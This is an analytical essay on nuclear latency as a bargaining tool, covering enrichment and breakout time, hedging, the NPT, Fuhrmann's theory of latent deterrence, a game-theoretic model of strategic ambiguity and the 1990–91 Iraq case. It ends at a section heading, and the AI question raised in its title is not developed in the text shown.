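# Nuclear latency as a bargaining chip, and whether AI capability could serve the same way

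## What nuclear latency is and how closeness to a bomb is measured

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons, held by a state that has not built them. Over the past 75 years, many governments have tried to use that capacity to gain safety from attack or, less often, to get aid, arms or a firmer promise of protection in return for not building nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about how often this has worked. A newer question is whether a state or company could bargain the same way with an artificial intelligence system it could build but has so far held back.

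In an unusually blunt example from 11 March 1977, General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, announced that Yugoslavia's research and industry could basically meet the needs of its armed forces. He warned that if anyone attacked, Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons and a third world war would follow. He said that whether it had to start making a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, treats the speech as a clear attempt to gain influence by raising the prospect of a new nuclear-armed state.

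Yugoslavia had some capability behind the warning, though how much is open to question. By 1966 it had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium at its nuclear institute in Vinca, outside Belgrade. Potter, Miljanic and Slaus (2000), in *Tito's Nuclear Legacy*, count two separate Yugoslav weapons programmes. Miljkovic, in a thesis at Central European University, finds that Yugoslavia had mastered the most sensitive technologies by the mid-1960s and dismantled the programme after ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. On that account, Kukoč was relying in 1977 mainly on what Yugoslav scientists knew how to do. He was asking other governments to reckon with a bomb that Yugoslavia did not have but could make later, a capacity known as nuclear latency.

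This capacity comes in degrees. Scholars once sorted states into nuclear and non-nuclear, but *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin 2019) describes how newer work places them on a spectrum. In *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017), the spectrum ranges from countries still struggling to run their first uranium centrifuges to those with stockpiles of bomb material. Counting latent states still requires a cut-off. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) sets it at a working plant for making bomb material. By that rule 32 states have been latent at some point, and ten have built weapons.

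### Why the material comes first

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material, build an explosive device around it, and fit the device to a missile, aircraft or other delivery system. The fissile material is either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and a state has to make it because neither occurs in nature in a usable form. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, while reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes have civilian uses in nuclear power, so a state can own the plants without admitting to any interest in bombs.

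Fuhrmann judges that obtaining fissile material is by far the hardest part of building a bomb. He cites the Harvard researchers Matthew Bunn and Anthony Weir, who held that making a bomb once the material is in hand is difficult, but less so than many people believe. Following the same reasoning, the United States has long worked to restrict the spread of enrichment and reprocessing while allowing, and often encouraging, other countries to build reactors. When the CIA asked in 1958 which non-nuclear countries could have a bomb within five years, it named only France, Canada and Sweden, and it chose them more for their access to fissile material than for their general industrial strength.

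Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, think a full assessment should also cover the military units trained to guard, move and fire the weapons, which a usable arsenal needs, and the government's plan for keeping the option open and benefiting from it. They concede that most analysts look at the material, because it is easier to observe and count than a warhead design or a plan. Analysts count it in "significant quantities", a unit defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly enough for one bomb.

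Getting to that point has usually taken a long time. Fuhrmann, drawing on a 2005 survey by Zentner and colleagues, reports that countries needed about six years on average to show that they could enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and about ten to produce significant quantities of material. Centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that many countries have recently chosen for enrichment, took longer. Eighteen countries have tried to develop them and seven have succeeded. Those seven needed an average of ten years to reach a first demonstration plant and fifteen to reach a large one; Iran needed twenty-one. These averages understate the difficulty because they exclude the eleven countries that did not succeed.

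They may overstate it for a rich country in a hurry. The United States had made little progress on either process when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and it had a deliverable weapon by July 1945. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialised state without any such plants might now build one in less than a year if it made the bomb its top priority. So a country with no enrichment or reprocessing may still be fairly close to a weapon, but its rivals are less likely to have noticed.

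### How enrichment works

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238, which enrichment removes. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas to partly separate the two isotopes. Each centrifuge separates them only slightly, so operators connect many together in what is called a cascade.

Suppose a plant starts with a thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven of which are uranium-235, and loses none of those seven. The table gives the total number of atoms left at each enrichment level.

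| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Atoms left, including the seven of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 |
| 5% | Upper end of ordinary power-reactor fuel | 140 |
| 20% | Research-reactor fuel | 35 |
| 60% | Few civilian uses | about 12 |
| 90% | Nuclear weapons | about 8 |

Reaching 5% means discarding about 860 atoms of uranium-238, while going from 60% to 90% means discarding only about four. Real plants lose some uranium-235 too, and effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but most of the work still comes at the beginning, at enrichment levels that sound harmless.

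Engineers measure that labour in separative work units, which combine the number of centrifuges, the time they run and how well each one separates. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, Goldston (2026) applied the measure to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% that Iran held in June 2025. Producing that stock had taken about 55,330 units, and raising all of it to 90% would take another 564. Iran had therefore already done 99% of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium, even though 60% is only two-thirds of 90%.

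Even the 90% figure is a convention. Lyman (2025) points out in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment* that uranium enriched to 60% can itself be used in a weapon. Albright and Burkhard (2022) made the same point three years earlier in *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters*, noting that the IAEA counts 41.7 kilograms of 60% uranium as a significant quantity because it contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. By that standard, the last 1% of the enrichment work, from 60% to 90%, is unnecessary.

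### Breakout time and what it leaves out

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb once it decided to. For uranium, it depends on the state's enrichment capacity and on the amount and enrichment level of the uranium it starts with. Starting with partly enriched uranium shortens breakout time drastically. Goldston estimates that a single cascade of 175 of Iran's better centrifuges could enrich enough uranium from 60% to 90% for a weapon every 25 days, and several cascades would do it proportionally faster.

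Breakout time became widely known through diplomacy over Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that the 2015 nuclear agreement capped Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated breakout time at "probably less than one week".

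Even when Iran needed less than a week to produce enough uranium for a bomb, it would have needed much longer to build one. In 2022 the State Department estimated that the remaining steps would take about a year. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress in 2023 that they would take "several months", without explaining his assumptions. At the time of the 2015 agreement, American intelligence had also allowed a year for those steps, and it assumed that Iran could carry them out while enriching the uranium, so the slower task would determine the date. By the State Department's estimate, the fall in breakout time from a year to a week therefore barely changed how soon Iran could finish a weapon, but it did reduce the warning. Inspectors could watch enrichment, and once that takes only a few days, the remaining work is of a kind that a government can hide more easily.

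Secrecy also complicates the estimate. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government thought Iran more likely to use hidden ones. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran was producing material at such sites. Levite and Dalton call the hidden route "sneak-out". They presume that it would take longer than an open dash because concealment would hinder the state's work, but they doubt that anyone could calculate the difference with much rigour.

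A breakout estimate measures the time from a decision to build a bomb, but the number of centrifuges doesn't determine when, or whether, leaders will make that decision. In 2025 American intelligence judged that Iran was not building a bomb, though it was by then days away from having enough uranium for one. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that analysts have a poor record of judging such intentions. In his view, past estimates tended to be alarmist and assumed that governments were determined to get the bomb when their nuclear work had other motives. Governments can also misjudge their own programmes, because experts may promise more than they can deliver, as Iraqi scientists apparently did to Saddam Hussein.

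Estimates differ widely even for Japan, which is open and well inspected. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year. Fuhrmann notes that some analysts estimate two years and others less than six months. American negotiators told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time was a convenient measure for setting limits on enrichment. It seems fair to treat it that way and to be wary of it as a forecast.

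Levite and Dalton prefer a broader test, which counts the time needed to build the device as well as to produce the material. They define a threshold state as one that has not decided to build a bomb but could acquire at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They argue that a state has passed the threshold once it has manufactured the fissile core and the other components, even if it keeps them in separate buildings. India and Pakistan were in that position in the 1990s, hours or days from assembled weapons, which was usually described as being "a screwdriver turn away".

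### Capacity, policy and arsenal

Latency describes a state's capability, while nuclear hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping the option to build a bomb within reach. In *Never Say Never Again*, a winter 2002–03 article, Levite identified hedging as a national strategy between the pursuit of nuclear weapons and the rollback of a programme. He wanted to explain why the dozens of nuclear states feared in the 1960s had never appeared. Part of the answer was that many governments had stopped partway, and Levite gave the United States most of the credit for creating a political climate in which they were willing to stop. He also warned that some might start again.

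Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, instead treats hedging as one of four ways of pursuing a bomb. The others are sprinting, hiding, and sheltered pursuit, in which a more powerful friend protects the programme. His book *Seeking the Bomb*, which MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* summarises, divides hedgers by their circumstances. Japan and Germany are "insurance hedgers", allies of the United States that worry that it will abandon them. Argentina and Brazil are "technical hedgers", with the machinery in place but no move to turn it into weapons. Sweden and Switzerland, which had no such close tie to Washington, are "hard hedgers". According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, a hard hedger's position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never", and the lack of a domestic consensus for weapons holds it back.

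Levite and Narang agree on most of the facts, but Levite emphasizes that a hedger has held back from building a bomb, while Narang emphasizes that it has kept a route to one open. Both readings fit Narang's count, in which at least 29 countries have made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 tried to develop bombs, and 10 succeeded.

A government may build an enrichment plant to fuel its power stations without considering weapons. Levite and Dalton use the word "latency" only for cases like this, where the capability is a by-product of something else. Fuhrmann, Volpe, and Whitlark and Mehta apply it to the capability whatever the motive. The broader definition is more practical for studying bargaining because outsiders can sometimes count centrifuges but can rarely prove a motive. Scholars disagree about Japan, for example. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of active plans for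 a weapons option there, while Fuhrmann and Narang both classify the country as a hedger.

In a dedicated weapons programme, unlike in hedging, leaders have decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann calls such a programme unrestrained, and gives as examples the American Manhattan Project and Iraq's effort under Saddam Hussein in the 1980s. The state is still latent until it has a bomb, but its leaders have no interest in keeping it latent. In a restrained programme, leaders have made no firm decision to build a bomb, and they usually want their rivals to know that they could build one but have not. The same centrifuges can serve either kind of programme, so observers look for work with no civilian explanation, such as preparing a test site.

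Israel is a different case, although people sometimes discuss it alongside these. Hardly anyone doubts that it has nuclear weapons, but its government refuses to confirm or deny it, a policy scholars call opacity. Observers generally date its first assembled bomb to 1967, and Fuhrmann excludes Israel from the latent group from that year on. Including it would attribute to latency any caution that Israel's actual bombs inspire, making the case for weaponless deterrence look stronger than it is.

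### What the treaty permits

Much of this is legal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them and to accept IAEA inspections. It does not define "manufacture". According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators understood that a state could come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. Many governments would renounce nuclear weapons only if they kept some way to get them in an emergency, and leaving "manufacture" undefined let them sign. A member can also withdraw on national security grounds with ninety days' notice, and in practice it would keep the plants and material it had lawfully built up as a member.

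The inspections, known as safeguards, also have limits. A government with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must declare all of its relevant nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is correct and complete, looking for missing material and undeclared activities. They have no mandate to investigate warhead design or missiles unless the UN Security Council grants one, and they depend on the state to let them in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

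Levite and Dalton point out an awkward side effect of inspections. A threshold state can use the agency's reports to document how much material it has accumulated, and can present the whole stock as legitimate because inspectors have counted it. This helps a government that wants others to take its capacity seriously, because an international inspector's figure is more credible than its own claim.

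The original bargain also rested on the assumption that making bomb material would stay difficult and hard to conceal. Centrifuges have weakened that assumption because they let states build and run enrichment plants far more covertly than the negotiators imagined. Levite and Dalton expect fissile material to become a less reliable early warning as more countries enrich uranium or recycle fuel.

### Deterrence and compellence

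Kukoč's warning was an attempt at deterrence, the use of a threat to stop another party from acting. Compellence is the use of a threat to make another party do something, such as grant a concession. North Korea used compellence in the early 1990s when it threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless the United States provided energy assistance. Volpe studies this use of latency. Fuhrmann, who concentrates on deterrence, says a deterrent threat is meant to preserve the status quo and a compellent one to change it.

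The distinction between deterrence and compellence is less clear between allies. In the early 1970s South Korea tried to acquire the means to produce plutonium to keep the United States from withdrawing its troops. Seoul was defending an existing arrangement, which looks like deterrence. But it also needed Washington to maintain a costly deployment that Washington was inclined to end, which looks more like compellence. Fuhrmann places American troop deployments on the border between the two. The distinction matters because claims of successful deterrence are harder to verify. Successful compellence usually produces a concession that historians can trace, whereas the absence of an attack may only mean that none was planned.

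## How a bomb that has not been built might deter an attack

To deter an attack, a government must be able to hurt the attacker, and the attacker must believe it might do so. The government must also convincingly promise not to inflict that harm if the other side does not attack. Nuclear-armed states seldom have trouble making this promise believable. If Russia threatened a nuclear strike to keep the United States out of Kaliningrad, Americans would not expect a strike if their country stayed out. Nuclear-armed states have more trouble convincing others that they would carry out the threat. During the 1961 dispute over Berlin, President Kennedy thought he could threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear war only if the freedom of all Western Europe was at stake.

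A state without a bomb can make only weaker threats, and for some of them the hardest part is promising restraint if the enemy holds back. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three such threats. The state can threaten to build a bomb, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. It can threaten to build one and then use it, which is deterrence by delayed attack. Or it can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one, which is deterrence by doubt. Governments sometimes combine these threats, and they often leave them unspoken because open nuclear threats hurt them diplomatically.

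### What the state threatens to do

Deterrence by proliferation threatens an attacker with having to live with a new nuclear-armed state, which would limit what the attacker could do later. The United States was free to invade Iraq in 2003 and to help overthrow Libya's government in 2011, but removing Kim Jong Un by force would be extremely risky. More nuclear states also mean more chances of an accident or a false alarm, and a leader who provokes a rival into arming may suffer politically at home. In a 2008 presidential debate, Barack Obama blamed the Bush administration's hostility for the growth of North Korea's arsenal.

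Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. The Shah of Iran hinted at something similar in 1974. The American ambassador, Richard Helms, took the remark as a warning that Iran would respond if Israel or Egypt acquired nuclear weapons. Nasser's warning did not stop Israel from building a bomb, and Egypt never built one.

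A state that threatens to build a bomb if attacked would need months or years to carry out the threat. The threat is fairly believable, since building a bomb is a much smaller step than using one, but building one also does the attacker less harm. The threat also depends heavily on reassuring a rival that the state won't build the bomb if left alone, because a rival that expects the bomb anyway has no reason to hold back.

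Deterrence by delayed attack goes a step further. The state threatens to assemble a bomb after fighting starts and use it against the attacker, perhaps days later, perhaps a few years. The delay matters less than it might seem, because even nuclear-armed governments tend to consider using their weapons only when a war is going badly. President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969, the first serious American attempt to bring nuclear weapons into the Vietnam War, came about four years after the first American combat troops arrived. Fuhrmann's main example is Japan, which by general agreement has no bomb but could make one fairly quickly. The threatened harm is enormous, but so are the consequences for a state that carries out the threat, so it is believable only when the state's vital interests are in danger. Reassurance is easier here, because few governments expect an unprovoked nuclear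 attack from a country that would first have to build the weapon.

Deterrence by doubt may involve no delay, because the state may already have a bomb. In the early 1990s the CIA put the chance that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons at 50-50. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, suggests that this uncertainty may have influenced some American officials when they considered military action in 1994. A potential attacker has to judge whether the bomb exists and whether the state would use it. As with ordinary nuclear deterrence, the attacker can be fairly confident that leaving the state alone will not bring a nuclear strike. But a government that encourages such suspicions also gives its enemies a reason to attack before it builds a bomb.

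### Three obstacles

A latent deterrent is weaker than a real one mainly because the bomb would take time to build. This delay causes several problems. One is that an attacker may not think that far ahead. Anyone can foresee that bombing North Korea might lead to nuclear war, but a leader who regards a country as non-nuclear may never consider what it could build during or after a war.

An attacker that foresees nuclear retaliation may still expect to avoid it. Before the bomb is ready, it can impose sanctions, offer aid or security guarantees, or bomb the nuclear plants. If it means to conquer the country, it only has to win before then. Germany and the Soviet Union took a little more than a month to carve up Poland in 1939, and probably no non-nuclear state today could build a weapon in the few days that the fastest conquests take. Latency also doesn't help a state that is five years from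 a bomb against an enemy that needs four years to win.

People also give less weight to penalties that come later. Criminologists have found that punishment tends to deter crime less when it follows a long delay, and a politician who provokes a rival into arming may have left office by the time the weapon exists. Fuhrmann considers this delay a serious weakness in deterrence by proliferation, where the penalty is already modest. Delay matters much less when the penalty is a nuclear attack, because the prospect of one in eighteen months is almost as frightening as the prospect of one tomorrow.

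Another obstacle is that carrying out the threat would hurt the state that made it. Nuclear forces are expensive. The Brookings Institution put American spending on them from 1940 to 1996 at $5.5 trillion. A small arsenal would cost far less, but its owner could still face sanctions and lose the support of friendly countries it relies on. The state also can't repeat the threat once it has built the weapons. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all, so a rival has good reason to think that a state will not build them over something minor.

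The third obstacle is that the threat may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered striking an enemy's nuclear plants. A rival may also start a war over an unrelated dispute, such as a border, because it expects to be in a weaker position once the other side has a bomb. Or it may start its own weapons programme. Doubt is especially dangerous because it deters by making other governments suspect the worst.

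### The conditions for success

Fuhrmann thinks a state can reduce these problems, though not remove them, if it has enrichment or reprocessing plants that its rivals know about, faces a threat serious enough to justify a bomb, and shows restraint.

The plants shorten the time needed to build a weapon, so an attacker has less time to prevent one. They also make other governments think about the possibility of a bomb. Argentina and Belgium could probably have built one at about the same speed in the early 1980s, and Belgium might have been quicker. But people worried only about Argentina, which was working on fissile material when Belgium was not. Belgium had attracted attention in the late 1950s, when it was planning the reprocessing plant that it ran from 1966 to 1974. Fuhrmann argues that the plants are more convincing than speeches because they are expensive and often bring foreign pressure,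 which a government would be unlikely to accept unless it was serious about keeping the option open.

Fuhrmann also expects the plants to make a preventive strike less attractive. A country at this stage usually has many sites. Brazil, for example, has nine fuel-cycle facilities and six reactors spread over four states. Such a country may also have secret sites, and it can move or hide equipment, as the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi did when he buried centrifuge parts in his garden. Bombing cannot destroy what the scientists know, and it may release radiation. Fuhrmann notes that attackers have tended to strike before a site was operating, and he suggests that after that point it might be too late to attack without unacceptable consequences. But Israel and the United States bombed working Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025, so this protection looks weaker now than it did when he wrote.

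High stakes make the threat to build a bomb more believable because a state that has just suffered a serious attack has more reason to build one despite the drawbacks. China began its push for nuclear weapons after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, and India began work on nuclear explosives after its 1962 war with China and the first Chinese test. During the Falklands War, a memorandum by American National Security Council staff warned that a humiliating defeat for Argentina would leave a nuclear weapons capability there "virtually guaranteed". Argentina lost and announced the following year that it could enrich uranium, but it never built a bomb. The memorandum is good evidence that officials take such threats seriously, though it does little to show that states carry them out.

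Fuhrmann counts a government as restrained if its leaders have not committed themselves to building a bomb, even if they are exploring the option. A government can signal restraint by accepting inspections and avoiding work that has no civilian use. This makes a preventive strike seem less urgent to its rivals and preserves the promise on which deterrence by proliferation depends. Volpe is more doubtful. He thinks a state that can make and weaponise fissile material will struggle to convince anyone that it will stop.

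Fuhrmann arranges the conditions as a decision tree. It starts with the plants, then asks about the stakes, and only then about restraint.

| Known enrichment or reprocessing? | High stakes for the defender? | Restrained programme? | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not reached | Not reached | Failure: the delay is too long and rivals have had no warning. Instability is possible. |
| Yes | No | Not reached | Failure: carrying out the threat would cost the defender too much. |
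| Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible success by proliferation or delayed attack. Doubt is unlikely to work, and instability is unlikely. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Possible success by delayed attack or doubt. Proliferation is unlikely to work, and instability is possible. |

Poland lacks the means to deter an attack by threatening to build a bomb. In March 2025 its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that the country should "reach for opportunities related to nuclear weapons", but it has no enrichment or reprocessing plants, and Fuhrmann calls its prospects bleak. Japan has these plants, but when Russian military aircraft briefly entered its airspace in January 2006, the stakes were too low for anyone to suppose that it would build a bomb in response.

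A state that could build a bomb faces a trade-off between showing restraint and racing for a weapon. If it convinces its rivals that it is restrained, they stop suspecting a hidden bomb, and that suspicion no longer deters them from attacking. If it races, they may begin to wonder whether it already has a weapon, but it can no longer offer to stay non-nuclear in return for being left alone. Fuhrmann thinks restraint is the better choice overall, and his statistics broadly support this. But restraint has limits. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test in 2006 to make South Korea more interested in getting a bomb, but North Korea was more worried about the United States, and no promise from Seoul could have changed that.

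The tree never predicts more than "possible success", because an impulsive leader, or one who badly wants what an attack would bring, may go ahead even when every condition holds. This allowance is sensible, but it means that a single failure can't refute the theory. Fuhrmann also makes some sharper predictions. A state with a pilot or commercial plant, able to make enough material for at least one bomb, should have more influence than one with only a laboratory, though even its benefits should be small and unreliable.

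### Could disarmed powers deter one another?

Most earlier arguments about weaponless deterrence concerned a world that had abolished nuclear weapons. Ford (2010), in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of nuclear facilities. Under that plan, a government tempted to seize the facilities on its own soil and build bombs would have to expect other governments to do the same.

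The journalist and disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell developed the idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*, it began in a 1978 conversation in which Schell and William Shawn of *The New Yorker* concluded that knowing how to make nuclear weapons could itself deter others from rearming. Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, within about a month according to a letter in The New York Review of Books. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* lists his steps as a freeze on existing arsenals, an agreement to abolish them, and then strategic defences.

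If one country cheated and built a bomb, the defences were meant to protect the others while they rearmed. Ford points out that the defences could also protect the country that cheated.

Schell believed that deterrence would work much as before. He compared statesmen to chess players who had learned to concede four moves before checkmate instead of two. They would see that aggression led to annihilation even though the last steps had not yet happened. Accidents and miscalculations would be less dangerous because no warheads would be ready to fire. After the Cold War, other writers called such a system "virtual nuclear arsenals". Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on the subject, saw "enormous potential" in the idea but admitted that it was too undeveloped for anyone to make a final case.

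The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1997) that the arrangement would collapse in a crisis, because states would hurry to arm in case a rival armed first and exploited its lead. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he added that states would cheat from the start, since warheads are small and easy to hide and each government would suspect the others of keeping a few. The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". Michael Quinlan, a former official at the British Ministry of Defence, objected that it assumed "a world-wide and long-sighted wisdom" on which nobody should rely.

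The economist Thomas Schelling worried as early as 1962 that a disarmed state might start a war to keep its enemy from rearming first. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, imagined a dozen or more countries with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of one another's nuclear facilities to attack. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, a country that expected to rearm slowly would want to start before the crisis became serious. A country that finished first would be tempted to use its new weapons to stop the other side from finishing.

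Ford, who later served as a US assistant secretary of state, also argued that weapon-building skills fade. Even with thousands of warheads, the United States had great trouble relearning how to make plutonium cores and a specialised material for one of its warheads after production had stopped. He doubted that a democracy would keep paying for expert staff and idle factories for decades, and warned that if it concentrated them in a few places to save money, an enemy could cripple the effort with a few strikes. He still thought the capacity to build weapons was useful to countries that already had weapons, because they could keep fewer in reserve.

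Some of these objections hardly affect Fuhrmann's theory. Gray was comparing potential weapons with real ones, and real ones are surely better deterrents. But a country such as Brazil has no arsenal to give up, so the relevant comparison is between having its plants and having none. The fear of a race for supremacy is also weaker when nine states have nuclear weapons, because a newcomer could not dominate them all. It could still dominate a neighbour that had neither a bomb nor an armed protector, and two latent rivals in that position would have much the same incentives that Waltz and Schelling described. Restraint helps such rivals if each believes the other is also holding back.

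Foreign intelligence services watch the plants and report on them, which partly answers Quinlan's objection. Leaders don't have to be especially far-sighted if their advisers keep raising the subject. Two other objections still seem serious to me, because the conditions don't overcome them. A latent state needs weeks or months to build a bomb, and some wars are shorter than that. The state also can't be sure of avoiding a preventive strike, because restraint protects it only if its enemies believe in that restraint.

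### A model of deterrence by doubt

Doubt about whether a state already has a bomb avoids the problem of speed, since the attacker cannot tell whether there would be any delay before the state could use one. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) use a game-theoretic model to work out when such doubt would protect a weak state. In the model, a big power decides whether to attack a small one. The small power starts without advanced weapons but can try to acquire them in secret, and it can admit or refuse inspectors who never make mistakes.

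Neither side is sure what kind of leader the other has. The big power's leader may be a dove, who doesn't want to attack even an unarmed opponent; a hawk, who will attack even an armed one; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the other side seems weak enough. The small power's leader is probably an ordinary ruler who wants weapons for defence, but there is a small chance that he is a "crazy" type who might share them with terrorists.

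If inspectors reveal everything, opportunists attack whenever they find the small power unarmed, so it has a strong incentive to arm. It always tries to arm in the range of costs that Baliga and Sjöström focus on.

If it keeps its capabilities secret, getting weapons does not change the chance of an attack, because the big power can't see them. They are useful only if an attack comes. Let *p* be the chance of an attack, *k* the cost of trying to acquire weapons, *σ* the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *γ* the value of the weapons to the small power in a war. An ordinary ruler tries only if *pσγ* is greater than *k*, which means that

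*p* > *k* / (*σγ*).

The big power makes a similar calculation. Let *a* be what it gains from attacking and *q* the chance that the small power is armed. Weapons would cost it *c* in a war and *d* if it left them alone. Setting aside the crazy type, it attacks if

*a* > *q*(*c* − *d*).

An example with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. Let *k* be 3, *σ* 0.5 and *γ* 10, so that the small power tries to arm only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60%. Let *c* − *d* be 20, and suppose that 60% of the big power's possible leaders would gain more than 4 from attacking. In equilibrium, the small power tries to arm 40% of the time. Half of those attempts succeed, so it is armed 20% of the time, and the big power attacks if it would gain more than 4. With full inspections, the small power would always try to arm and would succeed half the time.

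So secrecy can reduce the spread of weapons, contrary to what most people expect. But the small power cannot rely entirely on bluff, because the big power's doubt lasts only if rulers sometimes do try to arm. If ordinary rulers never tried, the big power would have much less to fear, more of its leaders would attack, and arming would become worthwhile again.

In the model, a small power that has built a bomb doesn't announce it, because it fears that the big power would take the announcement as a sign that the small power's ruler is crazy and attack. So armed and unarmed states are equally silent.

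Secrecy also leads to mistakes. In the example, a leader who gains between 0 and 4 leaves an unarmed country alone, which is good for the small power. One who gains between 4 and 20 attacks a country that may be armed, though he would have held back if he had seen the weapons. Whether the small power benefits overall depends on how many leaders fall in each range and how much it would suffer in a war. For the big power, doves and hawks have already decided whether to attack, so they prefer the secrecy that reduces arming, while some opportunists would accept a greater risk of weapons in return for knowing whom they can safely attack.

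The result depends on what weapons cost. If they are expensive enough, the small power won't seek them even under full inspection, and the big power gains nothing from secrecy. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably seek them either way. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) compares models with and without inspections and also finds that deterrence by doubt is the best outcome only under limited conditions, and that under others ambiguity leads to arming and conflict.

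The game also does not model nuclear latency directly, because its small power is either armed or unarmed, whereas a latent state is somewhere in between. Baliga and Sjöström recognised that a country partway through a programme might be especially vulnerable to attack, but left that problem for later work.

### Iraq in 1990 and 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and controlled the country within a week. Saddam Hussein then ordered a crash programme to produce a crude nuclear weapon by April 1991. Iraq had spent much of the previous decade building up its nuclear infrastructure, so the schedule was ambitious but conceivable.

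American commanders did not know how far Iraq's nuclear work had gone. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, feared that Iraq might already have a device and use it on his troops as they crossed the desert. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later described Saddam's nuclear effort as "hanging like a specter over the desert".

The coalition attacked anyway, beginning the air campaign on 17 January 1991 and the ground war on 24 February. Four days later President Bush declared Kuwait liberated, several weeks before Iraq's target date for a bomb. Fuhrmann uses the case to illustrate how deterrence by doubt may work, and says that Iraq inserted its nuclear capabilities into world politics without ever having a bomb. The generals did worry about those capabilities, but Iraq did not deter the attack, and nothing in his account shows that the worry changed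 the coalition's plans.

The outcome fits Baliga and Sjöström's model but does little to confirm it. Bush had said publicly in September that Iraq's aggression would "not stand", and he had much to gain from reversing it. In the model's terms he may have been a hawk, or an opportunist who thought an Iraqi bomb too unlikely to outweigh the gain, and either type would attack. The model also leaves out timing, which mattered in Iraq. Even if the generals had known the exact state of the programme, they would have had good reason to finish the war before April.

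Iraq was also a poor candidate for deterring an attack this way, by Fuhrmann's conditions. Its nuclear programme was unrestrained, so it could not offer to stay non-nuclear if the coalition did not attack. It was also trying to keep Kuwait, which it had just conquered, and that made a nuclear threat harder to believe than if it had been defending Baghdad from invasion.

Baliga and Sjöström have direct evidence that Saddam valued doubt, but it comes from a later period. After telling his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about it. He thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack, but the United States invaded in 2003 anyway.

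A different nuclear threat may have deterred Iraq in the 1991 war. MERIP's *Nuclear Counterproliferation in the Middle East* (1995) reports that the American secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately gave Iraq's foreign minister the impression that using chemical or biological weapons could bring nuclear retaliation. In August 1995 Iraqi officials told the chief UN arms inspector, Rolf Ekeus, that the warning had persuaded them not to consider using such weapons. They said this four years after the war and had their own reasons for what they told inspectors. If they were telling the truth, uncertainty did deter Iraq, but the uncertainty was about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons that everyone knew it had.

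## Why a threat to build needs a believable promise not to

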